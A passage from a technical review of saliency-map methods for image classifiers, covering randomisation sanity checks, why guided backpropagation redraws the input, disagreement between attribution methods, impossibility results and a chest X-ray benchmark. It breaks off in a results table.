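Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also trained a small convolutional network and a network with only fully connected layers on two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixel values, with their signs
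- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges

As a check, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero.

### Results by method

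Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM maps changed too, and training on shuffled labels made their highlighted areas more disconnected.

Randomising the weights hardly changed the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps in any of the networks. For an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps of digits, but the maps still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

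In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a photographed junco, a small bird, remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The absolute values stayed similar to those in the original maps, but the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The same pixels stood out, but whether they counted for or against the class had become arbitrary, which a display of absolute values would not show.

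Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends on how one measures change, although it is usually reported as passing. By structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals after randomisation as those of guided backpropagation. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have few details that could differ.

### Outlines that come from the image

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or information about the network. Its images looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges also fell on parts of the object that a person would expect to matter.

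The resemblance alone doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, since a network could rely on outlines. But it shows that a map can look like a good explanation without containing any information about the network. Only the randomisation test can distinguish these two cases.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline comes from multiplying by the pixel values. Take four made-up pixels from a white digit on a black background, where black has the value zero:

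| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The two networks' gradients have little in common, but both products are zero on the background and non-zero on the stroke, so the digit would appear whatever the gradient was.

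Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps for an Inception network looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was about half what it was with the multiplication. For a language model that classifies sentence sentiment, both versions changed. The numbers that represent a word have no visible outline to preserve, and adding them up into one value per word lets positive and negative values cancel. The researchers recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

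Even a plain gradient can trace edges if the network is simple enough. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the nine neighbouring values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The filter can be random and the edge will still appear. In deep networks, plain gradients did change under randomisation, so this effect can't be strong enough there to preserve the picture.

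### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the pixel values, so its outlines need another explanation. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that the method approximately reconstructs the input in a random network with one convolutional layer.

Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ a random filter and $v_i$ the random weight that connects this filter, at this position, to the class score. A filter is active if $w_i \cdot y > 0$. With $N$ filters, the patch's contribution to the guided backpropagation map is proportional to

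$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot y>0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

The active filters all have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components in other directions cancel out. For example, if the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first two are active and their average equals the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive weights, so with many filters the sum points in the direction of the patch. This happens for every class, because the positive weights of each class are equally random. The plain gradient uses both positive and negative $v_i$, which cancel on average, leaving only noise.

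The reconstruction works well in convolutional networks because each filter covers a small patch. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reconstructed the image better than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Deconvolution ignores whether a unit was active. It produced noise in a simple random network but a recognisable picture once the researchers added max-pooling, because pooling mostly selects active units.

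The proof covers random weights, and the argument for trained networks is less formal. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without these patterns disappear from the map. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer then combines the remaining patches in much the same way for every class. The map is therefore a partial copy of the image, filtered by the convolutional layers.

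The experiments on VGG-16 support this. Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the two maps differed much more with plain gradients than with guided backpropagation. They also added faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

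Another of their experiments shows that guided backpropagation does depend on some learned weights. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers, the map looked almost the same as it did for the fully trained network. But randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred it. The map may therefore help show which patterns the network detected in a photograph, but not why it answered "tiger cat" instead of "boxer".

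Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the account to several related methods, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among a unit's inputs according to how much each contributed. They show that the random weights don't need to follow a bell curve, as Nie's proof assumed, as long as they are equally likely to point in any direction. When they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. So guided backpropagation does depend on the upper weights in general, and random weights are a special case that leaves the reconstruction intact.

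### A product of two maps can fail

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which changes when the network's weights are randomised, by the guided backpropagation map, which hardly changes. The product hardly changes either, probably because Grad-CAM's coarse map gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same value. Suppose guided backpropagation gives 0.8 to a pixel on the outline of an ear and 0.1 to the pixel beside it. If Grad-CAM gives both pixels 0.9, the products are 0.72 and 0.09. If random weights reduce both Grad-CAM values to 0.5, the products are 0.40 and 0.05. The outline is eight times as strong as its neighbour in both cases, so the ear looks the same on screen.

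Gradient times input has the same weakness, because it multiplies the gradient by the photograph, and only the gradient depends on the network. A combination of methods therefore needs its own test, since the combined map may not visibly depend on the learned weights even when one of the methods does.

Guided Grad-CAM can still show which region supports a class, as Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment with online workers suggested. However, the fine detail inside that region may not depend on what the network learned.

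### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have decided the test's outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds most to the digit because the rest of the image is blank. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

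They express this as a question of cause and effect. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test, so it confounds the comparison. To isolate the effect of training on the map for an image $x$, one has to consider several tasks to which the image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 test includes only the ordinary task.

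Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network's output should depend on different parts of the image than a random network's. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

In the second, some pictures contained a rectangle or an empty circle next to the digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that the network had to identify.

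The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that didn't affect it. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one not trained on the pairs.

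The evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, so it doesn't show how often the methods succeed. But it is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the network. The results are also compatible with Nie's account if training on the new task changed the convolutional filters so that they no longer let patterns from the baboon through. Guided backpropagation would then show what the filters let through, which happens to be the correct answer on these tasks.

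Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the network to explain it, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested met it on suitable tasks. But the original result still matters for a user with ordinary photographs of single objects, who couldn't tell a trained network from a damaged one by looking at guided backpropagation maps.

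### Noise and incomplete randomisation

Guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation, but it did well when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) removed the pixels it ranked highest. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replaced the 30 most important patches with blurred copies, and recorded the fall in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

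One cause they identify is that the similarity measures reward noise. For a patch in two maps, $A$ and $B$, structural similarity includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and produced new random numbers every time would pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may partly reflect this and not their dependence on the weights.

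The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a calm lake surface, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger one.

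Skip connections also make ResNets more stable, because they carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals. Because the network had changed only partly, a faithful map should also have changed only partly.

The result of the removal test also needs some caution, partly because the altered images are unnatural. In addition, when a photograph contains one main object, a map of whatever the filters detect would score well on the test even if it were the same for every class. In the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, such a map would mark both animals. High scores on the removal test therefore don't answer Nie's objection that guided backpropagation is not class-discriminative.

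Zheng and colleagues also dispute the role of strong activations. They made maps from only the strongest 10% of VGG-16's activations and from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. Starting from the upper layers, the two sets of maps were practically the same, so the size of the activations can't explain why these maps are stable. The argument about skip connections doesn't depend on this point.

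Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. They also mention a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass the test if one keeps the signs.

### Repairs to the test and the meaning of a pass

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing maps. Similarity after randomisation rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for guided backpropagation, as Binder's analysis predicts. But the largest difference between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that this averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences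 between methods.

Their second version measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is randomised, instead of comparing maps directly. Complexity here is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. This version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order, and in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM below a map of random numbers. A coarse, smooth map can't become very complex, so Grad-CAM's low ranking may be due more to the measure than to Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also tested the reliability of the original test and both new versions, which scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Every attribution method's maps changed to some extent under randomisation, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version.

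The choice of similarity measure can also change whether a map passes the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that on VGG-16, LIME's maps kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after full randomisation, although their rank correlation was low. LIME scores regions taken from the image, so their borders stay the same whatever the network does. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomisation, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

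The result also depends on the network, so a pass on one can't be assumed to hold for another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients to three networks that locate objects in photographs. On EfficientDet-D0, the maps from both methods changed strongly when the network was randomised. This network has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the gradient. On Faster R-CNN, an older network, the guided backpropagation maps changed much less than the integrated gradients maps.

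Researchers still use the test, but they expect less of it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder's objections and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. Sarpong and Commey call both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Because of the problems with similarity measures and incomplete randomisation, however, it is necessary only that an explanation depend on the network, not that it reach any particular score.

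Passing the test shows that a map depends at least partly on the learned weights, but the map may still misrepresent their effect. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but in an experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted animals in a strip of the image that could not affect the network's output.

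## How far the maps disagree on one image, and why

The randomisation test examines one method at a time, but people often make several maps of the same prediction and must decide what to do when the maps differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

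Most of the 25 judged disagreement by the features at the top of the list. Eighteen also looked at the order of those features, and nineteen at whether each one counted for or against the prediction. Twenty-four thought that the importance values themselves were not comparable between methods.

In a separate survey, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a network that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 68% of the answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they preferred one, their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a match with their own intuition (32%). Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured faithfulness. People who choose by intuition favour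 plausible explanations, so they are likely to reject a map that shows a network using a shortcut.

### Disagreement on photographs

Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. The network was a ResNet-18. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, gave one value to each outlined segment. Both hide many combinations of segments, record the class score each time and fit a weighted sum to the results:

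$$\min_{\phi}\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(S(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_z$ is the resulting image, and $\phi_i$ is the importance of segment $i$. The two methods differ in the weights $\pi(z)$. LIME gives more weight to images that stay close to the original. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to images with nearly all or nearly none of the segments visible. Under the formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey, an image showing one segment out of ten gets 70 times the weight of an image showing five. With KernelSHAP's weights and every possible combination of visible and hidden segments, $\phi_i$ equals the segment's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that segment is revealed, across all possible orders of revealing the segments.

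LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers compared the gradient methods' maps pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs disagreed about as much.

Krishna and colleagues plausibly suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, but the experiment changed the methods along with the division. LIME and KernelSHAP are almost the same procedure, and an image with a few outlined objects has few regions for them to score differently. Nobody summed the pixel scores from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad over the same segments to see whether those methods would agree there too. Two maps can also both highlight a dog but rank its thousands of pixels in unrelated orders, so a correlation of 0.001 doesn't mean that they highlight different objects.

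The same study's results on tabular data suggest a possible cause. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second estimates contribution. On photographs, even methods that measure the same thing disagreed, perhaps because gradients are so noisy for single pixels.

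The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, but *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared it with LIME, SmoothGrad and several other methods. The maps were similar for most images but conflicted more visibly on larger ones. For a picture of a hockey player, LIME highlighted the ice, while Grad-CAM++ and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over image regions, highlighted the stick. For a picture labelled "seashore", about half the methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, marked a promontory. The survey treats this as a mistake by the methods, but the network may have used the promontory to recognise a seashore.

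In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, the differences between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM formed connected regions. On one network, the two maps agreed about the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its outer boundary. The differences between integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, were scattered across isolated pixels. A doctor could examine the disputed boundary, but would have no comparable region to examine among the scattered pixels. However, these maps show only one representative cell.

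None of these comparisons gives a figure for agreement between Grad-CAM and pixel-level saliency maps. The closest is Selvaraju and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps, but that figure depends on more than faithfulness. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* notes that Grad-CAM spreads similar values over large areas, which may affect how strongly its maps correlate with others.

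### A network with four pixels

For a photograph, nobody knows the correct map. A made-up network that looks at only four pixels is simple enough to work out exactly what each pixel does. It has two channels, and each activation depends on the brightness $x$ of a single pixel:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(4 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)\big), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(6 - 24x)$$

The first channel detects brightness. Its activation rises from 0 for a black pixel to 4 for a pixel with a value of 1, and stays at 4 for anything brighter. The second channel detects darkness, with an activation of 6 for a black pixel and 0 for any value of 0.25 or more. The class score uses the brightness channel at two positions:

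$$S = 2A_1(\text{top left}) + A_1(\text{bottom left})$$

For the image below, the score is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Activation of brightness channel, $A_1$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation of darkness channel, $A_2$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when the pixel becomes 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
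| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times activation, without averaging | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The strongest activation is the 6 at the top right, where the darkness channel responds to the black pixel. It contributes nothing to the score, because that channel has zero weight. A picture of what activates the channel would correctly show darkness but would not help explain this score.

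The saliency map is blank at the top left, although that pixel supplies 8 of the score's 9 points. The pixel's value of 2 is well past the point where the brightness channel stops rising, so a slight change has no effect. At the bottom left the channel is still rising, with a slope of 4, so brightening that pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4. The map correctly shows which small change would affect the score, and it misleads only readers who take it as a map of contributions.

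Multiplying by the pixel value changes the 4 at the bottom left to the correct contribution of 1, but leaves the top left at zero. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.2, a tenth of the range from 0 to 2, gives about 3.6 at the bottom left and practically nothing elsewhere, because such faint noise almost never brings the top left pixel below 1. Integrated gradients start from black, so they include the range over which the top left pixel raised the score. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients therefore pick different pixels as the most important, even though both are calculated correctly.

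Guided backpropagation would produce a blank map for this image. The signal going back to the bottom left pixel becomes negative when it passes through a weight of −4, so the method discards it at the next ReLU. Brightening the pixel raises the score because it reduces something that the network subtracts, but guided backpropagation doesn't show an effect that runs through two negative weights. Guided Grad-CAM would also be blank.

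The error in the Grad-CAM map comes from averaging. The gradients of the score with respect to the brightness channel are 2, 0, 1 and 0, and Grad-CAM multiplies all four activations by their average, 0.75. The bottom right pixel gets 1.5, twice as much as the bottom left, although the score does not depend on that pixel. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, avoids the error.

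Saliency and Grad-CAM have a rank correlation of about −0.26 on this image. But removing a pixel, integrated gradients, and gradient times activation without averaging all give exactly the same result. They agree because, in this simple network, each activation depends on one pixel, a black pixel gives the brightness channel an activation of zero, and the effects of the pixels add up. Real networks generally have none of these properties, and when the effects of pixels don't add up, it is unclear even what a correct map would be.

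### Pixels that matter only together

Suppose a network recognises a boxer only when it detects both a flat muzzle and floppy ears. Sarpong and Commey use the simplest score of this kind, $S = x_1 x_2$, on a two-pixel image. Both pixels have the value 1, so the score is 1, but it would be 0 if either pixel were black.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when one pixel becomes 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
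| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightening $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightening $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either pixel eliminates the whole score of 1, so the removal test credits each pixel with 1, for a total of 2. For the total to match the score, the two pixels must share a single point, although neither produces any score alone. Completeness requires only that their shares add up to 1, so any split satisfies it, including one that gives everything to whichever pixel came second.

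Integrated gradients from black and the Shapley value both split the credit equally here, which is appealing because the two pixels play the same part. This symmetry is a reasonable convention, but the network's behaviour doesn't require it. It also doesn't settle how to divide the credit when the pixels have different values. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method used the same baseline but divided the credit differently.

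One response is to credit the pair of features together instead of dividing the credit between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for scoring groups of features, because its theorems show that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. LIME's segments have a similar effect on photographs, since a muzzle and ears in the same segment share one score. The problem remains when the features lie in different segments, and someone has to choose the groups.

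### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even where the division of credit is clear, it may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) treat using an attribution as testing a hypothesis about the network. For example, a user might want to know whether slightly brightening a certain pixel would raise the score. The user applies some rule to the attributions to answer yes or no. The rule's sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes when the hypothesis is true, and its specificity is the chance of a correct no when it is false, each calculated for the network where that chance is lowest.

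The theorem covers every attribution method that is linear as well as complete, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that attributions follow sums, so if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, every pixel gets credit for its own function alone. For these methods, whatever rule the user adopts,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignored the image and guessed yes 70% of the time would do equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

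Two made-up networks with a single pixel show why. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 1:

$$g(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so a complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1 in both networks. But at the image, $g$ has a slope of 1, while $h$, which peaked at $x = 0.5$, has a slope of −1, so brightening the pixel raises $g$ and lowers $h$. A rule that uses only the attribution to predict the effect of brightening the pixel will therefore be wrong about one of the networks.

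The proof requires the set of possible networks to be varied enough to contain such pairs, a condition neural networks easily meet. Completeness constrains only the total change in output between the baseline and the image, so two networks with enough bends can have the same total change while behaving in opposite ways near the image.

*Sum-of-Parts* calls the theorem unsurprising, since nobody should expect a list of numbers to summarise a function with many bends. That is fair as mathematics, but people do read a high attribution as a prediction of what would happen if the pixel changed. A stronger reservation is that the theorem describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce networks like $h$. Attributions would then often predict correctly. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give little support for this, because results on image networks were also close to random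 guessing.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and the gradient gives the answer to this question directly, with slopes of 1 and −1. It would do badly on a different question, such as what happens when the pixel turns black. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods. The occlusion test does this when the question is what happens if a grey square covers the cat's head.

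The theorem concerns what one can infer from a single method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. In the example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree exactly, both giving the pixel 1 in both networks, but neither shows which way the score would move. Agreement between two maps is therefore weak evidence about any property of the network that both methods leave out.

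### Different questions

Some disagreements need no resolution because the maps measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024) demonstrated this in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, using simulated tabular data for which they knew each feature's true effect. They trained small networks on the data and checked how well the attributions followed the true effects from case to case. For continuous features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did about as badly as guessing. A feature with a linear effect has the same slope in every case, so the gradient can't show that the feature contributed more in one case than in another.

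They then tested the same methods on a different task, identifying which ten of twenty features affected the outcome. Plain gradients were now almost perfect for linear effects, since a feature that the network ignores has a slope near zero. Integrated gradients measured from the average feature values had followed the true effects closely in the earlier simulation but were clearly weaker here, so a ranking of methods is of little use without the task it was based on.

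Questions about images also differ in what they compare. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort them by whether the user asks about one class ("why husky?") or a choice between two ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by how broad the class is ("why dog?" or "why husky?"). Each question needs different evidence. Fur texture, for example, might distinguish the two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. They find that the usual tests of faithfulness cover only the simplest question, about a single class, so a map can score well and still not explain the choice between two breeds.

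The four-pixel network shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose a rival class has a score of 8, given by $2A_1(\text{top left})$. The top left pixel supports both classes equally, so the winning margin of 1 comes entirely from the bottom left pixel. The contrastive map is 0, 0, 1, 0. On screen it would look exactly like the saliency map, but only by coincidence. The saliency map is blank at the top left because of the saturated channel.

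### Different settings

The same method can also produce different maps when its settings change. If integrated gradients start from an image in which all four pixels have the value 1, instead of from black, the map changes from 8, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, −3, 0. The top left pixel's contribution drops to 0 because raising it from 1 to 2 doesn't change the score. The bottom left pixel now counts against the class because it is darker than the baseline. Both maps are correct, but the first shows why the score is higher than for a black image, and the second shows why it is lower than for an image of all 1s.

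Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement in studies such as Krishna's. They argue that rankings are sensitive to the choice of baseline. For example, two features might each add their own value to the score, with averages of 0 and 2 in the data and values of 1.5 and 2.2 in one case. With a baseline of zero, they contribute 1.5 and 2.2, so the second feature ranks first. With their averages as the baseline, they contribute 1.5 and 0.2, and the order reverses. Across many cases, however, each feature's two sets of attributions differ only by a constant, so they correlate perfectly.

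This explanation probably doesn't carry over fully to photographs. The simulated features were uncorrelated and their effects were additive, so each baseline had a single correct answer. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a convolutional network combines them at every layer, so two methods can disagree even with the same baseline, as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows.

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that attribution methods often leave unstated:

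- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare the input with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- how to vary the input around its present value
- what quantity to pass back through the layers

They propose that we can learn about the network from a disagreement only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This rule is useful for comparing, say, two versions of integrated gradients. For Grad-CAM, one would also need to keep the layer fixed, since the map changes with it. But a difference in settings can't excuse every disagreement. The 1.5 in the four-pixel Grad-CAM map, for example, can't be defended as the answer to a different question about the bottom right pixel.

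How far two maps disagree also depends on how agreement is measured. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two explanations with a correlation of −0.83 between their values but 1.00 between the ranks of their magnitudes. The same features matter in both explanations, but the signs differ. Saliency maps usually discard the sign, so a comparison of two such maps could miss this conflict.

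### Errors and how to find them

A map is wrong when it conflicts with what the network does, given the stated question the map is used to answer and its stated settings. The clearest case is the bottom right pixel in the four-pixel example, if one reads Grad-CAM in the usual way, as showing where the evidence for a class lies. Changing that pixel to any value leaves the score at 9. On a real network, one can apply the occlusion test to a region where two maps differ, with the reservations described earlier.

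Some errors come from the calculation. Integrated gradients with a single step reduces to gradient times input, which accounts for only 1 of the 9 points in the four-pixel example, so it fails the completeness check. Sampling methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad can give different results from one run to the next if they use too few samples. Krishna and colleagues largely avoided this by using more samples than others had recommended or by adding samples until the explanations stopped changing, so sampling is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.001.

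Maps may also differ because the networks themselves differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* compared Grad-CAM maps from several architectures trained to predict the same human judgements. Maps from different architectures mostly agreed only moderately, and much less than maps from networks with the same architecture. Since the method was the same throughout, the networks may have reached similar predictions from different parts of the image. Someone who compares Grad-CAM on one network with integrated gradients on another can't tell whether the maps differ because of the networks or the methods.

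Training can also reduce disagreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not used, it rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They suspect that the training makes the network more nearly linear, which would remove some of the saturation that makes sensitivity differ from contribution. They tested the method only on tabular data, and they acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a network more interpretable.

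## Chest X-rays: heatmaps against radiologists and hidden shortcuts

When two heatmaps of a photograph disagree, there is no correct map to check them against. Medical images have something close to one, because a radiologist can outline the part of a chest X-ray that shows the disease. Several teams have tested heatmaps against such outlines. But an outline only shows where the disease is, and the network may have reached the right answer by using something else in the image.

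### Heatmaps and radiologists on the same images

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2022). According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the team tested seven widely used heatmap methods on ten conditions, and the heatmaps consistently located disease less well than radiologists.

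Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) reused the study's data, CheXlocalize, to test language models that accept images, and in *Beyond Diagnosis* they describe how the original comparison worked. Two board-certified radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, to show how closely one group of experts matches another. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained only on which findings each X-ray contained, not where they were. The most representative point from a heatmap or a radiologist counted as a hit if it fell inside the reference outline.

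Averaged over nine findings, the hit rate was 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists. The gap varied a great deal, as six of the findings show:

| Finding | Images | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 90.3% | 97.2% |
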